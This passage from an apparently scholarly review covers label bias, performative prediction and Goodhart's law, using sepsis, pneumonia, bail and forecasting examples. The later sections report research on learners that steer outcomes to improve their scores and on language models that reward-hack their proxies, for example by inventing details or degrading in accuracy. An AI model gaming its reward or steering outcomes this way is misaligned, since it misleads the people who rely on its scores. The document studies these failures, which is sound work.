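A change in the patients tested could explain both figures. Suppose an evaluation includes 100 patients with sepsis, 200 who are seriously ill for other reasons and 700 who are well. The model always ranks a patient with sepsis above a well patient, but ranks a patient with sepsis above another seriously ill patient only 60% of the time, so its AUROC is 0.91. If the cut-off removes the well patients, because nobody orders a lactate test for them, AUROC drops to 0.60 even though the model has not changed. Sepsis now affects a third of the patients instead of a tenth, which raises AUPRC.

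The same study shows a similar contrast between triage categories, with no cut-off involved. Among patients in the most urgent category, 18.2% had Sepsis-3, AUROC was 0.74 and AUPRC was 0.34. In a much less urgent category, 0.1% had it, AUROC was 0.95 and AUPRC was 0.04. The figures before the first lactate order closely resemble those for the most urgent patients, so a change in the mix of patients is a plausible explanation, though this does not rule out some dependence on lactate.

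Yang and colleagues warn that any such cut-off changes which patients and hours are tested, so the drop in performance does not directly measure how much the model relied on doctors' judgement. The same is true of the first version's fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Whatever caused that fall, a score of 0.47 is still poor evidence that the model works as an early-warning system.

A cleaner comparison would use the same patients and hours, with and without the inputs that record clinicians' actions. It would still miss some effects, because a worried nurse may measure blood pressure more often, and those extra readings would remain in the data.

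Doctors' actions still affect the label after they are removed from the inputs. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if a patient had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whom no doctor suspected of having an infection could not receive a positive label, however ill they were. The model therefore partly predicts which patients doctors will suspect.

A related problem affects claims about early warning. Suppose a doctor orders a culture at noon, the model raises an alarm at 1 p.m., and the patient meets the definition of sepsis at 4 p.m. The alarm comes three hours before the label but one hour after the doctor acted. Yang and colleagues write the lead time before the label as the time from the alarm to the doctor's action (here −1 hour) plus the time from that action to the label (here 4 hours). Among the patients the model caught in Wong and colleagues'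 study, the median warning before the earliest order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

### When clinicians' actions are good evidence

For some purposes it doesn't matter that a model relies on what doctors already think. A manager planning tomorrow's intensive-care beds needs an accurate forecast of how many the hospital will use, and doctors' orders help predict that. A model can also pass on one doctor's concern to a colleague who has just started a shift. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call such predictions valuable and also suggest comparing a model based on doctors' actions with one based on a scan. If the first predicts low risk for a patient but the second predicts high risk, someone should look again.

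The defence is weaker if a hospital buys the model to detect illness before its doctors do, or if the hospital works differently. In the invented lactate example, the model learned that 20% of patients with an order have sepsis. If another hospital orders the test for everyone, the model will estimate a 20% risk for every patient, twice the true rate. At a hospital with few staff, doctors may order tests late or not at all, so the model would lack this evidence where an early warning could help most.

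Predicting sepsis well before the first order is useful evidence for a hospital that wants early warnings, but it does not prove that the patient was already showing recognisable signs. The model may have identified someone at high risk of falling ill later. Yang and colleagues propose that independent reviewers read each record as it stood at successive times, without seeing the outcome, later care or the model's score, and decide when the patient first departed from the expected course. An alarm after that point but before the doctors' first recorded response would support a claim of early recognition. The claim would hold only relative to the recorded response, because doctors may have become worried before they wrote anything down. The proposal includes no patient data, so it leaves open how often reviewers would agree on the time and how much the reviews would cost.

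## Outcomes that depend on decisions and on the prediction itself

Doctors' decisions change patients' outcomes as well as their records. If a doctor gives antibiotics in time, a patient who would have died may live. The patient is then correctly labeled as a survivor, but that label reflects both the illness and the treatment.

### One patient, two possible outcomes

Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes. For a given patient and treatment, Y₁ is the outcome if the patient receives the treatment, and Y₀ is the outcome if the patient does not. Let T be 1 for patients who receive it and 0 for the rest. The recorded outcome is then

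Y = T·Y₁ + (1 − T)·Y₀.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, call this assumption consistency. A treated patient's record contains Y₁, but nobody observes that patient's Y₀.

*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a case from 1995. A team that included Rich Caruana trained models to predict death among pneumonia patients, to help doctors decide which patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. A neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86. But a program that learned explicit rules from the same data learned a rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors suggested the likely reason was that they gave asthmatics more care, often admitting them directly to intensive care, which lowered their death rate relative to other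 pneumonia patients.

Suppose 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if treated at home, but only 5% die in intensive care. Of other pneumonia patients, 10% die with ordinary care. If every asthmatic goes to intensive care, a model trained on the records correctly predicts 5% for asthmatics and 10% for everyone else. A hospital that gave its beds to the patients with the highest predicted risk would send asthmatics home, where their risk is 20%.

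### Why cleaner labels do not help

Tal calls this problem target specification bias, a mismatch between what decision-makers want to predict and what the labels represent. The doctors wanted to know how likely patients would be to die if they all received the same care. This quantity is counterfactual, meaning that it depends on conditions that may not have occurred. The labels recorded which patients died under the care they actually received.

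Every label could be accurate, in which case an audit of the death records would find no errors. The label is also not a proxy in the way that spending is a proxy for need, since both the label and the target are deaths. Tal uses "label bias" only for labels that don't record what they were meant to, as when a test misses a disease. But target specification bias is a form of label bias in the broader sense used above.

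Tal compares the problem to measuring time. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free from outside disturbance, which no laboratory can fully achieve. Scientists therefore vary conditions such as the density of the atoms, estimate how the clock would behave under ideal conditions, and include the uncertainty of that estimate in the clock's stated accuracy. Tal wants designers to report a model's accuracy similarly, relative to the quantity doctors care about. This is harder in a hospital, because doctors can't withhold intensive care from asthmatics to see how they would do without it.

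Tal rejects the objection that machine learning is only meant to predict real outcomes, arguing that labels are stand-ins for the quantity of interest, so matching them is not enough. This argument is persuasive when a prediction guides treatment, but a hospital forecasting next month's deaths under its current practices needs to predict actual outcomes.

"The same care" also does not specify which care. A doctor deciding who gets a bed needs to know each patient's risk both at home and in hospital. Admission does not help a patient whose risk is 50% in either place, but it greatly helps an asthmatic whose risk falls from 20% at home to 5% in hospital.

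### Estimating the unrecorded outcome

Designers can sometimes estimate what would have happened from the records of similar patients. For such estimates, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues require ignorability and positivity as well as consistency. Ignorability means that, among patients with the same recorded facts, treatment is unrelated to their potential outcomes. Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment.

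Suppose there are 100 patients with mild pneumonia and 100 with severe pneumonia. Doctors treat 80 of the mild patients and 20 of the severe patients at home, and 4 of those mild patients and 6 of those severe patients die. The death rate at home is 10%, but it would be higher if everyone stayed home, because most of the patients treated at home had mild cases. Counting each mild patient treated at home 100/80 times and each severe patient treated at home 100/20 times gives 5 mild and 30 severe deaths, or 17.5% of the 200 patients.

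This correction fails if doctors admit every asthmatic, because there are then no asthmatics at home to reweight. It also fails if doctors choose whom to admit using something they don't record, such as how breathless a patient looks. More records of the same kind can't reveal that second failure, because they would lack the same information.

Treatment can also change how well a label reflects what it is meant to measure. Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed data from the study of the hospital cost algorithm. Among patients without medical need, the cost label wrongly indicated need for 37% of those outside the care programme and 64% of those enrolled. Among patients with medical need, it missed 39% of those outside the programme and 13% of those enrolled. This fits the idea that closer supervision raises costs whether or not a patient is seriously ill. A correction that assumed the same error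 rates for everyone would be wrong for enrolled patients.

### Missing outcomes in bail decisions

Some decisions prevent a label from existing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) explains that US judges can release a defendant before trial, with or without conditions, set a money bail or order detention. Courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit another crime if released. Someone in jail cannot miss a court date, so the records show these outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels.

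Suppose judges release 60 of 100 defendants with identical records and detain the other 40. Of the 60 released, 12 miss court, so a model trained on them predicts a 20% risk for all 100. But if the judges noticed warning signs in the courtroom that aren't in the records, the detained defendants were probably riskier. Recording the detained defendants as "did not miss court" would make the error worse by lowering the prediction to 12%.

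If ignorability holds, 20% is the right estimate for everyone. Without it, the records establish only a range. Anywhere from none to all of the 40 detained defendants would have missed court, so the rate if everyone were released lies between 12% and 52%. Data from lenient judges can narrow this range. Suppose the court assigns cases to judges at random, and one judge releases 90 of every 100 such defendants, 24 of whom miss court. If this judge released all 100, the rate would be between 24% and 34%. The same range applies to other judges' defendants, because random assignment makes the groups similar.

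*Ground(less) Truth*, by Guerdan and colleagues, distinguishes selective labels from an intervention's effects on the outcome, though both can occur together. For example, a judge may order supervision for some released defendants, which could make them less likely to miss court. These defendants have labels, but the labels depend on what the judge ordered.

### When the prediction drives the decision

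In these examples, people made the decisions first and a model learned from the results. Once an organisation starts using a model, the model's predictions can affect later decisions. According to Liu and colleagues, over 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself false. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road and sends drivers there, which makes the road busy.

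Ordinary risk assumes a fixed population. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using that model. Performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ((X, Y); θ)], where (X, Y) comes from D(θ).

The model now affects the result in two ways, through its predictions and through the cases on which designers score them.

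*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, claims that a model's predictions are performative whenever they concern people. This claim is too broad, because a prediction must have some way to affect the outcome, and the hidden scores in Dutta and colleagues' sepsis study had none.

### Harmful predictions that look accurate

Doctors sometimes withhold a burdensome treatment from patients they expect to die soon anyway. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show that a model can harm patients by leading doctors to withhold treatment, even while its measured performance improves.

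Their example is radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones (the numbers here are invented). Radiotherapy does nothing for the first group but doubles six-month survival in the second.

| Tumour | Survival when the hospital treats everyone | Survival when the hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% (treated) |
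| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% (untreated) |

A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients, and a model trained on their outcomes correctly predicts survival rates of 60% for one group and 40% for another. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital then gives radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%, who are exactly the patients who do not benefit from it. Overall survival falls from 50% to 40%, but AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

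Comparing predicted and actual survival rates would reveal a problem, since the model predicts 40% for patients whose survival has fallen to 20%. But if the model had predicted 20% from the start, perhaps because its training data came from a hospital that did not treat fast-growing tumours, withholding treatment would make the prediction correct and the comparison would reveal no problem.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in a simple setting, that a model whose predicted rates are correct both before and after deployment did not change outcomes. Either it did not change who received treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment had no effect.

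A useful model can look worse after deployment. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack and half have a 10% risk. The hospital starts treating the patients the model flags as high-risk, and their risk drops to 10%. AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.50 because the treatment worked, and a manager who looked only at AUROC might withdraw the model.

The formal results cover a model with one yes/no input and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful self-fulfilling models even when treatment effects weren't extreme. These results show that AUROC can rise while patients are harmed, but they don't show how often that happens in real hospitals.

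To find out whether a model helps patients, they recommend randomly giving some caregivers access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-assisted advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Comparisons over time are weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment, but warn that it is hard to separate the effect of such tools from the effect of wider criminal justice reforms.

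Retraining can undo a model's benefits. After the hospital starts treating high-risk heart patients, its new records show a 10% risk for them. A model retrained on those records no longer flags them, so the hospital stops treating them and their risk returns to 40%. The next retraining starts the cycle again. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) uses the term "performative bias" for the error that an earlier model introduces into later training data. A retrained model should instead predict each patient's risk under the treatment policy that would apply without a model. Estimating that risk from records requires assumptions like ignorability and positivity.

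### Can a public forecast come true?

A forecast is self-consistent if announcing it makes the outcome occur with the forecast probability. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed in the 1950s that at least one such forecast exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount. On a square graph of the outcome against the forecast, an unbroken line from the left side to the right must cross the diagonal, where the two are equal.

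The heart attack example breaks this condition if the hospital treats only patients whose predicted risk is above 20%. Those patients then have a 10% risk, while untreated patients have a 40% risk, so no forecast matches the actual risk.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) argues that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence outcomes, but often undesirable. For example, if accuracy is judged by averaging over many patients, the hospital's model could give a random two-thirds of high-risk patients a forecast just above 20% and the rest a forecast just below it. The group's average risk would then be 20%, close to what the model predicts, but the third with forecasts below 20% would miss an effective treatment.

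There can also be several self-consistent forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Because readers act on the forecast, announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance makes that chance correct. The bank's customers have good reason to prefer 10%, but all three forecasts are equally honest.

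### When training rewards steering

A forecaster can improve its score by making the outcome easier to predict. Suppose that announcing a probability p makes an event occur with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The expected squared error is

(0.2 + 0.6p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.6p)p² = 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p).

| Announced probability | Actual probability after the announcement | Expected squared error |
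|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The forecast that matches the event's true probability gets the worst score. A forecast of certainty gets the probability wrong but scores better, because the forecast itself makes the event less uncertain.

Training on a fixed set of records gives a model no incentive to do this, because new predictions can't change old outcomes. Suppose the forecaster has always announced 0.5, and the event has happened half the time. On those records, announcing 1 has an average squared error of 0.50, compared with 0.25 for the honest forecast, so training favours 0.5. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into the loss on existing data and the change in loss that comes from moving to new data. For an announcement of 1, the split is

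0.20 = 0.50 + (0.20 − 0.50).

They call reducing the first part learning and reducing the second part steering. Training on old records can only do the first.

Repeated retraining does not necessarily reward steering either. If the first announced prediction is 0.9, the event happens 74% of the time, so retraining on the results changes the prediction to 0.74. Further retraining gives 0.644, then about 0.586, and the predictions approach 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function meets certain conditions and the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. Without those conditions, retraining can fail to reach a stable model, as when the hospital alternates between treating and not treating its heart patients.

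Oesterheld and colleagues find that repeated retraining and several related methods lead to self-consistent or nearly self-consistent forecasts. This is reassuring about honesty, but retraining can still lead to a harmful forecast, such as a 90% chance of a bank run. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data these models produce give no reason to revise them.

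Choosing models by their live results can move forecasts in a different direction from retraining. If a company tests the five forecasts in the table in separate but similar regions and keeps the one with the lowest error, it will choose 0 or 1, even if nobody intends to manipulate the outcome. When the announced forecast is 0.6, retraining would lower it to 0.56, while selection would favour raising it.

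In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this distinction. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner acts as though the incentive were absent. In one test, a model had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the right prediction for both was always zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the variation in the other at the next step. If both have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives a total expected squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for one adds about 0.25 to its error but removes an error of 1 on the other, for a total of about 1.25.

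Ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often made the dishonest prediction, even though the loss function had not changed.

Avoiding this kind of selection does not guarantee safety. In another test, an agent could take a reward now at the expense of a larger one in the next round. Its objective counted only the current reward, so it should always have taken the immediate one. But in three of five runs, an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, chose the larger, later reward 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so the delayed reward from one choice tended to arrive as it made the same choice again, and Q-learning wrongly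 credited the current choice.

The team also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased users' interest in its topic and affected how often they returned. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The researchers built these changes into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can speed them up but doesn't measure how much a real recommender changes its users.

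Steering outcomes is specification gaming only if the designers would reject it, and sometimes they want it. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning that helps a driver avoid the crash it predicts. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that a loss function can reward good outcomes as well as accurate predictions. A hospital's loss function could, for example, penalise every heart attack.

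This matters for methods that minimise performative risk directly, such as those in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021). Its authors, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, point out that stable models can have a much higher performative risk than the best available model. But if the loss measures only squared error, minimising performative risk in the example above means announcing 0 or 1.

### Remedies and their limits

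Researchers have tried to remove the incentive by changing how they score forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is proper when the forecast cannot affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes this, and that McCarthy stated the assumption in 1956.

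Oesterheld and colleagues drop the assumption that forecasts don't affect outcomes and show that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which a dishonest forecast scores best. A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the event's probability once the forecast is announced. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1. Even weak influence can cause a mismatch. If announcing p makes an event occur with probability 0.2 + 0.2p, the self-consistent forecast is 0.25, but the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 0.17, which makes the actual probability about 0.23. In the team's simulations, errors above 5–10% were common, though the setting was deliberately simple.

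For events with two possible outcomes, they show that designers can make the error as small as they like by choosing a suitable scoring rule. One can build a proper rule from any convex function G by paying G(p) + G′(p)(1 − p) if the event happens and G(p) − G′(p)p if it does not. When the best forecast lies between 0 and 1, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p),

where f(p) is the actual probability after the announcement. The aim is to make G″ large relative to G′. With G(p) = e²⁰ᵖ, the ratio G′/G″ is 1/20. In the main example, the best-scoring forecast is then 0.575 and the actual probability is 0.545, a gap of only 0.03.

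But this rule penalizes errors very unevenly. Even when forecasts have no influence, it penalizes a small error near 0.5 about 3,000 times as much as the same error near 0.1, so a forecaster has little reason to be careful about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits, but it also concerns events with two outcomes.

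Krueger and colleagues tried changing the training process instead. Their method, context swapping, moves learners between copies of an environment, so when one learner steers a copy, the next learner there gets the benefit. It greatly reduced steering in the two simple tests, although some small populations of learners still chose the delayed reward up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

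A forecaster could also give conditional forecasts, such as a patient's chance of survival with radiotherapy and without it. A doctor with both numbers for a fast-growing tumour would see that treatment helps. But each patient either gets radiotherapy or doesn't, so the outcome can test only one of the forecasts.

Designers could also score a model only on randomly chosen cases where nobody sees its forecast. The model then can't improve its score by influencing the outcome, and the hospital learns what happens without the model's help. But for heart patients, this means withholding a warning that could have led to effective treatment.

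## What happens when an imperfect measure is optimised

Using an imperfect score to pick out extreme cases, such as the riskiest patients or the best of a thousand answers, can mislead people even when the forecasts don't affect the outcome.

Let G be the goal, M the measure and e the error, so that

M = G + e.

Here, G is the construct and M is a label or model score that stands in for it. Choosing the cases with the highest M favours both high G and high e, so the chosen cases tend to look better than they are. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically exceeds the item's value.

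This is one form of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

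### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four variants of the law in 2018, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

- Regressional: the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, for example because it contains noise. A hospital that enrols the patients with the highest risk scores will enrol some whose scores were too high by chance.
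- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. A model that predicts which answers people prefer may learn from answers of ordinary length that longer is better, and then favour answers that are far too long.
- Causal: the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing one does not change the other. If a college's model predicts graduation from library visits, making visits compulsory would raise the predictions but perhaps not the number of graduates.
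- Adversarial: somebody manipulates the measure. Loan applicants who discover that a credit model rewards small repaid loans may take out and repay several before asking for a large one.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose G and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. M then has variance 2. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 1% by M averages 2.67 × √2 = 3.77 on M. G and e contribute equally to the variance of M, so this group averages half of that, 1.88, on G.

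| Cases selected | Average M | Average G | Average G if G itself could be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

Half of the apparent gain is error at every level, but stricter selection keeps raising G.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, by using Bayes' rule. Here that means replacing each score M with the average G of cases with that score, which is M/2. Halving every score corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking, so the same cases are chosen.

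The correction can change the ranking if some scores are noisier than others. If the error variance is 1 for patients with long records and 3 for new patients, a new patient who scores 3 has an expected G of 0.75, while a patient with a long record who scores 2 has an expected G of 1.

### When large errors are common

Whether stricter selection keeps working depends on how quickly large errors become rare, which is described by the tail of the error distribution. Suppose an employer tests applicants, half of whom are suited to the job (G = 1) and half not (G = 0). The table shows the percentage of applicants reaching each cut-off who are suited, for three kinds of error, all independent of G. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1. The exponential error becomes about 2.7 times rarer with each extra point of size. The power-law error is at least x with probability 1/x³, for x of 1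 or more.

| Cut-off | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |

With a cut-off of 11, a suited applicant needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and an unsuited one needs at least 11. Under the power law, their chances are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,331, so close that passing is weak evidence of suitability. With normal error, a suited applicant is 7 times as likely as an unsuited one to pass a cut-off of 2, and about 110 times as likely to pass a cut-off of 5.

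El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for a goal whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection on the measure gets stricter, the average goal value among selected cases rises to a plateau if the measure's error is exponential. If the error follows a power law, that average rises and then falls back to the average for unselected cases.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define the possible outcomes as the cut-off rises. If M stays positively correlated with G among the selected cases and G approaches its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. In the benign regime, which occurs when G and e are both normally distributed, the correlation falls to zero but G still approaches its maximum. In the example with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 among all cases and about 0.30 among the top 1%, yet stricter selection still raises G.

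In the weak regime, the average G stays below its maximum, as it does with exponential or power-law error. In the strong regime, the average G falls to its minimum. The weak regime can still be harmful. Under power-law error, raising the cut-off from 2 to 11 lowers the percentage of suited applicants from 89% to 57%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called such outcomes strong because M and G become negatively correlated among the top cases.

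The overall correlation between M and G therefore isn't enough to decide how strict selection should be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the error is heavy-tailed, selecting fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive even with a correlation of 0.9. If G and e are instead normal and independent, the top 1% by a measure with the same correlation average 2.40 standard deviations above the mean on G, compared with 2.67 when selecting on G itself.

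### When the error depends on the goal

Raising the cut-off removes the cases closest to it, so the average G falls exactly when those cases have a higher average G than the cases that remain. This can happen when the errors are independent of G, as with the power law, but dependence between G and e can make the fall much larger.

Majka and El-Mhamdi first let a normal goal and a normal error be correlated. If G has variance a, e has variance b and their covariance is c, the average G above a high cut-off m is approximately

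m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This falls as m rises only if a + c is negative. Since a + c is the covariance between G and M, such a measure would have been negatively correlated with G before anyone selected on it. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this out by assuming that a is larger than b. In their normal model, if selecting on a measure helps at first, selecting harder on it continues to help.

The other case combines an exponentially distributed goal, G, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when G is small. The highest scores come mostly from cases with low G, so the average G above the cut-off score falls towards zero, its minimum, as the cut-off rises. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Raising the cut-off tenfold divides the average G by about 100 for one error distribution and by about 1,000 for another with a lighter tail.

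Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that when goal and error are both light-tailed, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. That is too broad, because their proof covers only jointly normal goals and errors, and strong Goodhart can occur in other light-tailed cases. Suppose the applicants' errors are normal with mean zero in each group, but the standard deviation is 1 for suited applicants and 3 for unsuited ones, perhaps because some unsuited applicants have seen the questions and others guess badly. The suited share rises from 50% with no cut-off to 63% at a cut-off of 0, then falls to 39% at 2, 13% at 3 and below 0.1% at 5.

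Checking the average and spread of the errors would not rule out such a collapse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of G. G still falls without limit, because the error's tail is heaviest where G is lowest.

### The 2022 experiments with reward models

Designers train a reward model on human comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its scores to guide a language model. In best-of-n sampling, a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Designers can also use the scores to train the language model itself through reinforcement learning.

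In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as this optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict its choices. As they optimised answers against a proxy, the gold score first rose and later fell.

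The team measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Writing d for its square root, they fitted the change in gold score, R, with these formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

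Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how strongly further optimisation erodes it. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. It falls back to its starting level at d = 5, but getting there would take nearly 200 billion answers, so in practice selection may never do more harm than good.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

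Independent, normally distributed error can't explain the fall, because G would then keep rising with M. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation finds answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

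Optimising a proxy can fail even if only a few answers fool it. Suppose an answer's quality equals its rank on the proxy, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% are worthless. A random answer has an average quality of 0.49, and choosing the highest-ranked of 10 answers raises the average to 0.81. With 100 answers, there is a 63% chance that the highest-ranked one is worthless, so the average falls to 0.36. With 1,000 answers, it is almost zero. The scores and errors in this example are bounded, so the collapse does not require a heavy tail.

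### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. So the rise and fall occurs with more than one training method.

Khalaf and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, the true reward under best-of-n and similar methods changes in one of four ways as optimisation increases: it rises steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the theorem alone doesn't make a fall inevitable, because steady improvement is one of its possible outcomes.

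Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its theory, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. This implies that designers should let the language model move further from its starting point when they have more data, but that this distance should grow slowly with the amount of data. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of its logarithm by only about 40%.

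They tested the data part of this rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, and it fitted well. But for the smallest proxy, the logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. They also tested the rule by selecting and reweighting existing answers, without using human preferences or training the language model further.

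In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against two proxies and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score, compared with 50% in the normal example above. But the gold score levelled off and later fell by no more than 0.10 standard deviations.

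Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model moves away from its starting point. The evidence is thin, since it includes only one exploratory run with a weaker penalty, in which the gold score fell by 0.067. But it fits earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who ran most of their reinforcement learning without a penalty and found that adding one worked like stopping training early.

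A flat gold score can also hide large changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained language models against two proxies, neither of which rewarded factual accuracy. Models trained against one proxy invented details in answer to 97–100% of questions about nonexistent studies, laws, towns and the like, up from 83–95% before this training. Models trained against the other did so for only 17–30% of these questions, but left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

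In other runs the gold score did fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model rewarded according to written grading rules. The model's score on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a worse result for a legal reasoning model, whose accuracy ended 43 percentage points below where it started. Of 320 test problems, it got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers became longer and gained citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test, accuracy dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the KL divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01, so staying close to that model doesn't always prevent a decline. These runs differ in their models, tasks and rewards, so comparing them can't show why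 one levelled off and the others fell.

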